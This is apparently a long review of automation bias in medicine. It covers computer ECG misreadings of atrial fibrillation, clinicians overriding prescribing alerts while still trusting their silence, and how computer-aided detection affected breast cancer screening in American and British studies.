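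Lindow and colleagues did a similar study in primary care, where doctors have less training in reading ECGs. They collected ECGs that a computer had diagnosed as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related disorder, at 31 Swedish health centres over six months in 2016, taking only the first from each adult patient. Two experienced readers reassessed all 988 tracings, and a third checked those where the computer's diagnosis seemed wrong. The computer had misdiagnosed 89 patients (9%). It was wrong in 34% of its flutter diagnoses and 7% of its fibrillation diagnoses.

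The records contained the doctor's own reading for 77 of the 89 patients. Doctors accepted the computer's error in 36 of these cases (47%) and corrected it in 41. In nine cases they asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. If those nine are among the 41, doctors who relied on their own reading corrected 32 of 68 errors. But a doctor who asks a cardiologist probably already has doubts, so asking about every ECG might not work quite as well.

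Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the false diagnosis. Ten went to an emergency department, one was referred for cardioversion (a procedure to restore a normal rhythm), and several had heart scans or wore portable monitors. Most of the 89 patients had not come in with symptoms that suggested a rhythm disorder. About half were there for a routine appointment, and only 3% had complained of palpitations.

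The records showed no major bleeding in the 12 patients, but the group was too small for this to be much reassurance. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on these drugs. If each of the 12 had taken them for a year, 0.35 to 0.52 bleeds would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 60 to 70%. Only five of the 12 had a corrected diagnosis on record by the time of the study, so some of the others may have taken the drugs for much longer.

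These 12 patients are about one in 1,100 of the 13,011 people who had an ECG at the health centres in those six months. The risk to any one patient was small, but in a region of 200,000 people, several patients a year would risk bleeding for no benefit. In Sweden a specialised service sees everyone who starts an anticoagulant, and Lindow and colleagues suggest that skilled readers at that service should check the ECG again. This could catch errors before they did lasting harm, but it would not prevent needless visits to the emergency department.

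*Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) found many fewer uncorrected errors in a Korean hospital. Two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs and found 98 false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and 119 cases where the computer had mistaken atrial fibrillation for something else. Only 17 of these 217 errors remained uncorrected. Some patients with uncorrected errors had inappropriate tests or treatment, but none came to serious harm.

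| | Computer diagnoses that were false | Errors left uncorrected | Needless drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues, hospital | 442 of 2,298 ECGs (19%) | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 39 patients |
| Bae and colleagues, hospital | 98 of 938 ECGs (10%) | 17 of 217 errors (8%), including missed cases | Number not given |
| Lindow and colleagues, primary care | 89 of 988 ECGs (9%) | 36 of 77 recorded readings (47%) | 12 patients on anticoagulants |

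The figures of 8% and 47% differ partly because the studies defined a corrected error differently. Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if a repeat ECG produced the right computer reading, even if no doctor had noticed the error. The rest of the difference may be due to the doctors' training or how easily they could consult a specialist.

Bogun and Lindow could find only false alarms, because they started from printouts that said "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter". Their samples left out patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had called a normal rhythm. The Japanese task force describes several such patients who went untreated for years. It also describes a 71-year-old man whose check-up ECG clearly showed atrial fibrillation. The machine printed a different diagnosis, and he was told to come back in a year.

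Missed atrial fibrillation may be more common than false alarms in heart clinics. Of 272 consecutive computer errors at a Japanese cardiovascular clinic, 51 were missed atrial fibrillation. At the check-ups, errors about atrial fibrillation were mostly false alarms. The record studies could easily underestimate the total harm, because a missed case can lead to a stroke, which is often worse than a few months of needless anticoagulants.

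### Why doctors change fewer readings now

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) compares automated reports with the versions that physicians finalised at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports overall, but the rate fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023. The researchers tentatively attribute the fall to improvements in the software. It could also mean that physicians missed more of the software's errors.

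Physicians' growing deference to the computer would produce the same trend. Suppose the computer is wrong on 42 of every 100 reports and physicians correct them all. If a better program makes only 18 errors and physicians correct them all, the rate of changes falls to 18%. The rate also falls to 18% if the program still makes 42 errors but physicians correct only 18, leaving 24 wrong reports in patients' records. The researchers had no independent correct reading, so they couldn't tell these two cases apart.

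The software versions in use give some further evidence, and it is mixed.

| Period | Reports that physicians changed | Reports from version 22 | Reports from version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42% | under 1% | 0% |
| 2013–14 | 31% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 48% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 39% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019–20 | 22% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 26% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 18% | 2% | 98% |

Better software could explain the drop after 2021–22, since version 23 had almost completely replaced version 22 by 2023. It does not fit the earlier drop, when the rate of changes fell from 48% in 2015–16 to 22% in 2019–20, because version 22 was the main program in both periods. Even if physicians had left every version 23 report in 2019–20 unchanged, they would have changed only about 25% of the reports from version 22 and its predecessors, which also produced the 2015–16 reports.

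Something other than the version number must have changed, but not necessarily the physicians' trust in the computer. Different physicians may have read the ECGs, or the hospital may have had a different mix of patients. Eight physicians supplied half of the reports in the sample, so a change in their work schedules could have moved the rate considerably.

Physicians' editing habits also affect the overall edit rate. The eight busiest readers deleted 76% of the computer's pacemaker terms, while their colleagues deleted 51%. Some edits clearly changed the diagnosis. For example, physicians removed "anterior infarct" (damage to the front of the heart from a heart attack) from 45% of the reports that contained it. Other edits changed only the wording, so a physician who stops rewriting clumsy phrases lowers the edit rate without trusting the computer more.

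A better test would have cardiologists read the ECGs from a random sample of the unchanged reports in each period, without seeing the computer's interpretation. If more of the recent reports were wrong, physicians would be letting more errors through.

### Lack of skill or automation bias

In the blog post *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, Smith, an emergency physician, describes what looks like plain automation bias. A patient with sepsis had an ECG that showed atrial flutter, but the computer had printed "sinus rhythm". Smith called the treating doctor, who ordered another ECG. The computer again reported sinus rhythm, and the physician who over-read the tracing agreed. Smith thought the second ECG probably showed atrial fibrillation, which a later ECG confirmed.

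Smith blames the printout and cites a 2019 study he co-wrote. It covered 500 ECGs on which at least one of two programs had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The hospital's conventional program was right on 80.2% of them, and physicians who over-read its output were right on 90%. When the program was wrong, the physicians were right only 62% of the time. Over-reading halved the errors, from 99 to 50, but the physicians left about 38 of the program's mistakes uncorrected.

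The computer may have misled the physicians, and Smith takes the 62% as proof that it did, but nobody had them read the same tracings without the printout. The studies by Bogun, Bae and Lindow also lack an unaided control, so some of the uncorrected errors may reflect a lack of skill rather than automation bias.

Mant and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison, because they had general practitioners read ECGs without the software's interpretation or any information about the patient. The doctors wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 114 of the 1,355 tracings that did not show it. Many false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in primary care could therefore occur without computer interpretation.

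The software had also wrongly reported atrial fibrillation on ten of these tracings, and the doctors made the same mistake on three of the ten. They made it only about 8% of the time on tracings that the software had not called atrial fibrillation. The ECGs that the software misread seem to have been harder for the doctors as well.

The difference of 17 percentage points between this 30% and the 47% of errors that Swedish doctors accepted cannot reliably be attributed to the printout. The 30% is based on three out of ten, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and lack of skill could explain almost none of the accepted errors or all of them. The Swedish doctors also saw their patients, used a different program, and were not reading a batch of 100 ECGs for a study.

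Automation bias probably contributed to the errors that doctors accepted in Sweden, because in Tsai's controlled experiment the printout accounted for about half of the residents' agreement with wrong diagnoses. If the same proportion held in Sweden, the printout would account for about 18 of the 36 accepted errors. This is a guess, since Tsai's residents read a variety of ECGs, not just those with suspected atrial fibrillation.

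Smartwatches raise the same problem. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026) gave 196 Israeli doctors 40 recordings with the watch's diagnosis attached, and the diagnosis was wrong for half of them. On recordings of atrial fibrillation, the odds of a doctor misreading the rhythm were 32 times as high when the watch was wrong as when it was right. Frequent practice with such recordings protected the doctors, but clinical experience and confidence did not. The doctors never saw the recordings without the watch's diagnosis, so the 32-fold difference combines the influence of the diagnosis with the difficulty of the recording.

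Doctors who often misread ECGs may also have good reason to trust the computer. The British general practitioners read 1,454 standard ECGs, missing 20 cases of atrial fibrillation and wrongly diagnosing it in 114 others. On the same ECGs, the software missed 16 cases and wrongly diagnosed ten. Doctors who had copied the software would have made 26 errors instead of 134. The software found 12 of the cases that the doctors had missed. Bogun and Lindow began with the computer's mistakes, so they could not count patients like these, whom a correct printout might have helped.

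## Why clinicians override most prescribing alerts and still rely on them

Field studies find that prescribers in hospitals and clinics dismiss most of the alerts they see, which seems to contradict experiments showing excessive trust in prescribing software. Most of the medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues obeyed false alerts and missed errors that the software had not flagged. Practising clinicians also show signs of depending on the software, even though they dismiss most of its warnings.

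### How often prescribers override alerts, and how often they are right

Physicians at a Rotterdam hospital complained to van der Sijs, who led its electronic prescribing project, that the system produced too many useless alerts, and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the thesis by van der Sijs (2009), includes a 2006 review of 17 publications. In the studies that gave figures, prescribers generally overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, but at one hospital they overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses.

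Override rates have stayed high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that prescribers override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). A slightly earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%. Rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so any average depends heavily on which hospitals it includes.

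Many of these overrides are justified. In two studies that van der Sijs reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false positives, which can occur when an allergy record is wrong or a medication list is out of date. Doctors can also be right to override a valid alert if the drug's benefits outweigh the danger and they can watch for side effects. In a primary care study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of physicians' overrides of valid alerts. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate and staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, mostly with good reason.

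Other studies are much less reassuring. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. A typical figure is not very useful when the range is this wide. The variation presumably reflects different kinds of alerts and different standards for judging them.

Few overrides lead to harm that a doctor could have prevented. In three studies in the 2006 review, between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts preceded an adverse event. In the two studies that also judged preventability, preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where prescribers overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. If the 0.8% rate held there, about 50 of those overrides would still have led to preventable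 harm.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for unjustified overrides. Van der Sijs describes it as a mental state in which too many alerts have used up a clinician's time and energy, so that he or she ignores important alerts along with trivial ones. In the emergency department where 28 of 382 alerts were appropriate, a doctor who investigated every alert would have found a real problem about once in 14 attempts. Dismissing every alert unread would have saved a lot of time and usually done no harm, but the doctor would have missed the real problems.

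Some evidence fits this account. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. At a Boston teaching hospital, the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years, which is consistent with doctors gradually losing patience.

Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported how often overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more convincing explanation for overrides when clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ, clinicians are still telling alerts apart, rightly or wrongly.

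On that test, the evidence for fatigue is mixed. Van der Sijs and colleagues had an observer watch residents enter orders on two wards in Rotterdam, without telling the residents the study's real purpose. Alerts appeared for 34% of the orders, and the residents overrode 91% of the alerts. The override rate was high for all three types of alert but varied: 98% for interactions, 89% for overdoses and 80% for duplicate orders. The difference is clearer at the hospital where prescribers overrode only 27% of serious overdose warnings but 93% of minor interaction alerts.

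Prescribers also respond to narrow alerts that give them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients who break the drugs down slowly because of their genes. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and the rate did not rise over time. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% for the others (37 of 949, calculated from the study's counts). Prescribers presumably saw little reason to withhold a drug that the patient had already tolerated.

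### Signs of dependence

Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2007), in *Overdependence on technology*, studied hospitals that had introduced computerized order entry. They found that a system failure could cause chaos without adequate backup, and that some clinicians could no longer work efficiently without the computer. Users also had false expectations about the data and how the system processed it, such as assuming it was running a check when it was not.

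Only the last of these findings is close to automation bias. A hospital that struggles when its computers fail depends on them as it depends on electricity, but its staff may still check every order carefully. *Organization-wide adoption of computerized provider order entry systems* reports a survey in which 82% of physicians and 83% of nurses agreed that order entry had increased "computer dependency", which is ambiguous in the same way. The interviews in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* are more relevant, because prescribers complained of excessive alerts and also saw a risk of relying on the system too much. Such interviews show that the two problems occur together, but not how often.

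In a 2006 review, van der Sijs warns that physicians may feel safe when no alert appears. But the software often misses important interactions. In a test of 16 clinically important drug interactions, pharmacy programs detected between 44% and 88% of them. The review also cites some evidence against dependence. Experienced and inexperienced hospital doctors triggered dosing alerts equally often, and the researchers took this as a sign that the junior doctors were not relying on the software. This is weak evidence, because both groups could have relied on it equally.

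Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) retells a case, documented by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, in which a nurse trusted a computer over a correct record. A doctor had ordered Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, for a patient with new seizures. A pharmacy staff member typed "DIL" into the computer, was interrupted, and then ordered diltiazem, a heart drug, by mistake. The nurse who collected the evening's medicines noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display did not match the patient's medication record, but assumed the display was right. The patient received diltiazem and developed very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

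That was a commission error, made with the contrary evidence in front of the nurse. Patient Safety Solutions also describes a case in which software failed to warn anyone. A physician misread "U-100", an insulin concentration, as a dose of 100 units, when the patient's usual dose was 10. The pharmacy system had no dose limits for insulin, so it raised no alert. The dose surprised the nurse, but she scanned the barcodes on the syringe and the patient's wristband, found that they matched the order, and gave the injection. She still felt uneasy, so she checked the patient's records, discovered the error and treated him before he came to serious harm.

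A barcode scan can confirm that a syringe matches an order, but not that the order is sensible. Patient Safety Solutions believes that a nurse working before such systems existed would have questioned the dose. That is plausible, although nobody can know. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016), a column by the institute's American counterpart, suggests that such lapses may happen because people put less effort into a task, or feel less responsible for it, when an automated system is doing it too.

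### Obeying warnings and trusting silence

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, while reliance, in this narrower sense, is taking no precautions when there is no warning. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested the distinction, and Meyer developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

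A perfectly rational user's compliance would depend on how often a warning is right, and their reliance on how often it is safe to do nothing when there is no warning. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. This would explain how a doctor who sees dozens of pointless alerts a week, and hardly ever learns of a danger the software missed, could override nearly every alert and still feel safe when none appears. Similarly, mammogram readers dismissed most CAD prompts, yet some of them found the absence of a prompt reassuring.

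There is good experimental evidence that an alarm's misses weaken reliance on its silence without weakening compliance with its alerts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and others had an alarm that was right on only 60% of trials, with errors that were all misses for one group and all false alarms for another. Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded to every correct alarm. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they clearly had not trusted its silence.

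The effect of false alarms is disputed. As expected, they made students less willing to believe the alarm. But the students who had false alarms also did worse at the joystick task than those with a perfect alarm, even on trials with no failure and no alarm (p < 0.01). They were apparently watching the gauge when they could have left it to the alarm, so false alarms had weakened their reliance on the alarm as well.

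Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, found the same asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". They also did some trials without cues as a control. The green cue's accuracy did not affect how students responded to the red cue, but the red cue's accuracy affected how they responded to the green one (p = 0.004). Students relied on the green cue when 95% of red cues were right and ignored it when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were right in both conditions. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call compliance and reliance "separate, but related, forms of trust".

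This is a problem for the solution to the puzzle. If people stop relying on software when a quarter of its warnings are false, we would expect doctors whose alerts are mostly worthless not to rely on it at all.

Clinicians probably rely on alerts partly because they seldom find out when the software has missed a dangerous order. The students in both experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right, and half of the trials contained a failure or a target. Dangerous prescriptions are much rarer. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, the rate in the study that Goddard cites, and that the software flags only 7 of them, about as poor a result as that of the worst pharmacy program. If it raises alerts on 340 orders in all, as on the Rotterdam wards, the other 660 include 8 dangerous ones. An order without an alert is then safe 98.8% of the time, only slightly more often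 than the 98.5% for all orders. Even so, a doctor could use this software for months without seeing a reason to doubt that orders without alerts are safe.

Doctors may also skip checks for reasons unrelated to trust in the software. They may be short of time, or they may expect a pharmacist to catch any error, which van der Sijs lists as a possible cause of careless overriding. The distinction between compliance and reliance explains how doctors can override alerts and still rely on them, but the laboratory evidence does not show that it is the main reason they do both in hospitals.

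### What override logs leave out

Prescribing systems automatically log overrides, so the override rate is easy to calculate, but a high rate does not rule out automation bias. When the software fails to raise an alert, the log has no entry, so it cannot reveal omission errors. Suppose two doctors each order a dangerous drug and no alert appears. The override log will be the same for the doctor who looks the drug up and cancels the order as for the one who relies on the absence of an alert and goes ahead.

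Logs are not much better for measuring commission errors. The Rotterdam log kept only the alerts that physicians overrode, so van der Sijs and colleagues needed an observer to count the ones physicians followed. Even a log of both kinds would not show whether the followed alerts were correct. If prescribers override 900 of 1,000 alerts, the other 100 may include both alerts that prevented errors and alerts that kept patients from getting drugs they needed.

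A hospital could learn more by having pharmacists review a random sample of the orders that raised no alert. The pharmacists would find errors that both the software and the prescriber had missed, but they could not tell how many were due to automation bias without a comparison group of prescribers working without alerts.

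## What computer-aided detection did in breast screening programmes

Unlike prescribing logs, cancer registries reveal missed cases because they record which women developed breast cancer after a mammogram. Researchers can link registries to screening records to count the cancers that readers missed in everyday practice, with and without CAD.

### How CAD spread in the United States, and why Europe differed

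The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected films. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites another such test from 2000, in which radiologists had missed 21% of the cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. Radiologists would have to act on every correct prompt to achieve that reduction, and the readers in the British trial by Taylor and colleagues did not do so.

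Radiologists were slow to adopt CAD until insurers paid more for it. They used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, increased its payment for CAD, and by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year.

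Payment was probably not the only reason. Clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which a program can analyse without anyone scanning them first. Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, who led two of the large American studies, also pointed to radiologists' legitimate concern about missing cancers (AuntMinnie, *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*).

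In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so researchers there wanted to know whether CAD makes that radiologist more accurate. European guidelines call for two independent readings, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012). A second reader increases the number of cancers found by 4 to 14%, but specialist readers are scarce. Britain was about to extend screening to more age groups, an increase of around 30%. CAD would let the same number of experts read more mammograms, according to Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors workload* (2008). British researchers therefore tested whether CAD could replace the second reader.

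### Seven facilities before and after CAD

Fenton and colleagues published their first study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. It covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, and 2,351 of them were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening, according to *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, and all seven used ImageChecker, the same program as in the British trial.

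| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before CAD | With CAD | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | <0.001 |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | <0.001 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 0.90 |

Radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms after their facility adopted CAD, and found almost no additional cancers. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls for each additional cancer, but they seem to have assumed that the measured rise in sensitivity was real. The detection rates in the table would give about 620 recalls per additional cancer, though the difference between those rates is so small that it could easily be due to chance.

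False prompts probably explain the extra recalls, since the software placed up to four marks on the average mammogram. The facilities that never adopted CAD recalled 11.2% of women, so the recall rate at the seven adopters rose from below that level to above it. But only 38 radiologists worked at those seven facilities, and other changes there could also have affected the before-and-after comparison.

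The study provides much weaker evidence about missed cancers, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. A simple calculation that ignores the clustering of readings by radiologist gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +10 percentage points for the change in sensitivity.

The manufacturer iCAD quickly objected that the software in the study was five to nine years old, as reported in Health Imaging's *iCAD comments on NEJM study that knocks CAD*. Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, thought Fenton and colleagues should have assessed how long radiologists take to get used to CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Why NEJM study CAD wrong*. Fenton's team did repeat the analysis without the first three months of CAD use and found much the same results. But the facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average, so the study could not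 show what happens after several years.

The American College of Radiology (2007) argued that the design of Fenton's study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. Sensitivity can hide a benefit because researchers calculate it from cancers diagnosed within a year. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 such cancers, and CAD leads them to five others that would otherwise have been diagnosed two years later. They have found 85 of 105, so sensitivity rises only from 80% to 81%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms would capture the whole gain, but it barely changed in Fenton's study.

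Fenton's second study, in 2011, partly tested these objections because it followed more facilities for longer. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* puts its sample at 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. At these facilities, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

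The odds ratio for specificity with CAD, adjusted for patient differences and the year of the mammogram, was 0.87, compared with 0.68 in the 2007 study. The smaller effect on recalls fits the claim that software or readers had improved, though the first seven facilities may have been unusual. CAD still showed no sign of increasing the number of cancers found (odds ratio 1.01). The two studies are not independent, because both used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium and their periods overlap.

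Fenton and colleagues also had to assume that once a facility had CAD, its radiologists used it on every mammogram. If radiologists sometimes read without it, the true effects, good or bad, would be somewhat larger than the estimates.

### One reader with CAD or two readers without it

The British trial CADET II had a much more favourable result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that researchers led by Fiona Gilbert enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. They randomly assigned the women to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the films were therefore read both ways, and differences between patients could not affect the main comparison.

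Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and single reading with CAD found 198 (87.2%). Specificity was 97.4% with double reading and 96.9% with single reading and CAD. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with single reading and CAD, a small but significant difference.

The two procedures did not find all the same cancers. Screening detected 227, and if at least one of the procedures found each of these, both found 170, only double reading found 29, and only the single reader with CAD found 28. These percentages are not comparable with the American sensitivity figures. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) explains that they are too high because Gilbert's team did not yet have complete data on cancers that appeared after a negative mammogram.

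CADET II's results differ from Fenton's partly because the studies used different comparators. CADET II had no group in which one person read the films without CAD, so it did not directly measure what CAD adds to a single reader. If the second reader improved detection by 4 to 14%, as in earlier studies, one reader alone would have found roughly 175 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added roughly 7 to 23. The published totals do not show whether the second reader helped that much in CADET II.

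The British readers were also better prepared. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) reports that they had four days of training, two of which simulated routine screening with CAD on old films. Readers in England and Wales see about 5,800 cases a year, whereas about half of the mammograms read with CAD in Fenton's first study went to radiologists who read 2,000 a year or fewer. The British readers also had a later version of the software, and they worked under a trial protocol, knowing that researchers would compare their decisions with those of two colleagues. Any of these differences could have made them less likely to follow a false prompt or to skimp on their own search.

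Even the higher recall rate in CADET II may not be due to false prompts. NEJM Clinician notes that when two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers made the decision, and such arbitration can cancel a doubtful recall. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that centres using CAD should also have arbitration to keep recall rates low.

Guerriero and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with CAD would save £1,176 in reading costs per 1,000 women, but that further tests for the additional women recalled would cost about £764. Including equipment, maintenance and training, CAD would cost between £227 and £590 more per 1,000 women than double reading, depending on the size of the centre. The national programme had not adopted single reading with CAD.

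### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues (2015) answered two of the objections to Fenton's work. They studied only digital mammograms, taken between 2003 and 2009, and excluding each radiologist's first year of CAD use did not change their results. Their data covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women at 66 American facilities. Radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the examinations. The researchers followed each woman for a year or until her next screening, and identified 3,159 cancers.

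They also compared how each of 107 radiologists read mammograms with CAD and without it. These radiologists had done both, generally because they worked at more than one site.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| All radiologists: specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| All radiologists: cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 107 radiologists who read both ways: sensitivity | 89.6% | 83.3% |
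| 107 radiologists who read both ways: specificity | 89.6% | 90.7% |

Among all radiologists, CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers found, and the extra recalls seen in Fenton's studies did not recur. But when the same radiologists were compared with and without CAD, their sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower with it. This difference was only just significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

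This result also depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as in the whole sample, about 230 of them had it, and the radiologists missed about 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The entire difference therefore comes from about 14 or 15 women. Lehman and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this subgroup analysis.

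In an editorial published with the study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD, according to Imaging Technology News' *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve* (2015). The case for ending the payment does not depend on the finding about the 107 radiologists, because if CAD neither helps nor harms, insurers are still paying for a tool with no benefit.

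### Did automation bias cause the missed cancers?

The same radiologists' lower sensitivity with CAD could reflect automation bias, if they searched less carefully or took a missing prompt as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues mention this possibility. The 107 radiologists' slightly higher specificity with CAD is also consistent with it, since readers in the British trial recalled fewer healthy women when CAD left a film unmarked. But the adjusted difference in specificity was not significant, and radiologists might recall fewer women at one workplace than at another for reasons unrelated to CAD.

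Comparing each radiologist's results with and without CAD controls for differences in skill, but not for differences between patients. In the full sample, 73% of the women screened with CAD had had their last mammogram about a year before, compared with 58% of those screened without it. Frequent screening lowers measured sensitivity because the previous mammogram has already caught the easier cancers. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened 9 to 15 months after their last mammogram and 88% for those screened after about two years.

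Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this interval, age and ethnicity, but could not rule out that clinics used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. Information on breast density, which makes cancers harder to see, was missing for 40% of the examinations without CAD and 14% of those with it. The model for the 107 radiologists apparently did not adjust for the year or site of the examination, so a change of equipment or workplace could have contributed to the result.

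The size of the loss also makes it unlikely that missing prompts explain all of it. If CAD failed to prompt a quarter of the cancers correctly, as in the British trial, and correct prompts did not help the radiologists in Lehman's study, their sensitivity on the cancers without correct prompts would have had to fall by about 25 percentage points to lower their overall sensitivity by 6.3 points. Alberdi and colleagues found a loss that large only on nine hard cancers in their 2004 experiment, and a much smaller one in the British trial. However, the confidence interval around the 6.3-point difference includes much smaller losses, which missing prompts could explain.

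In CADET II, the software had correctly marked many of the cancers that the single reader with CAD missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, the reader ignored correct marks on 16 of the 201 cancers for which Gilbert's team knew what the software had marked. The researchers found no obvious pattern in these decisions. If the 16 were among the 29 cancers that only double reading found, the software had correctly marked more than half of those 29.

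The kinds of cancer radiologists found are better evidence that the prompts influenced them. CAD was especially likely to mark calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that are often the visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts. In Lehman's study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without it (p = 0.03), but they found no more invasive cancers (2.9 per 1,000 with CAD and 3.0 without). In Fenton's first study, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found after the facilities adopted CAD (p = 0.049).

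A shift towards the cancers the software marks best suggests that the prompts worked as intended. It would be evidence of automation bias only if radiologists had also begun to overlook other cancers. The detection rate for invasive cancer fell in Fenton's study, from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, but chance could explain the fall (p = 0.32). Detecting more DCIS is also of doubtful benefit, because many of these early cancers grow slowly and some would never have harmed the woman.

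The studies by Fenton and Lehman and the CADET II trial all lack a record of what the reader using CAD would have decided about the same mammogram without the prompts. Other researchers have asked radiologists for a decision both before and after seeing the prompts. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, summarised in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers on their own, and CAD led them to the other eight. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

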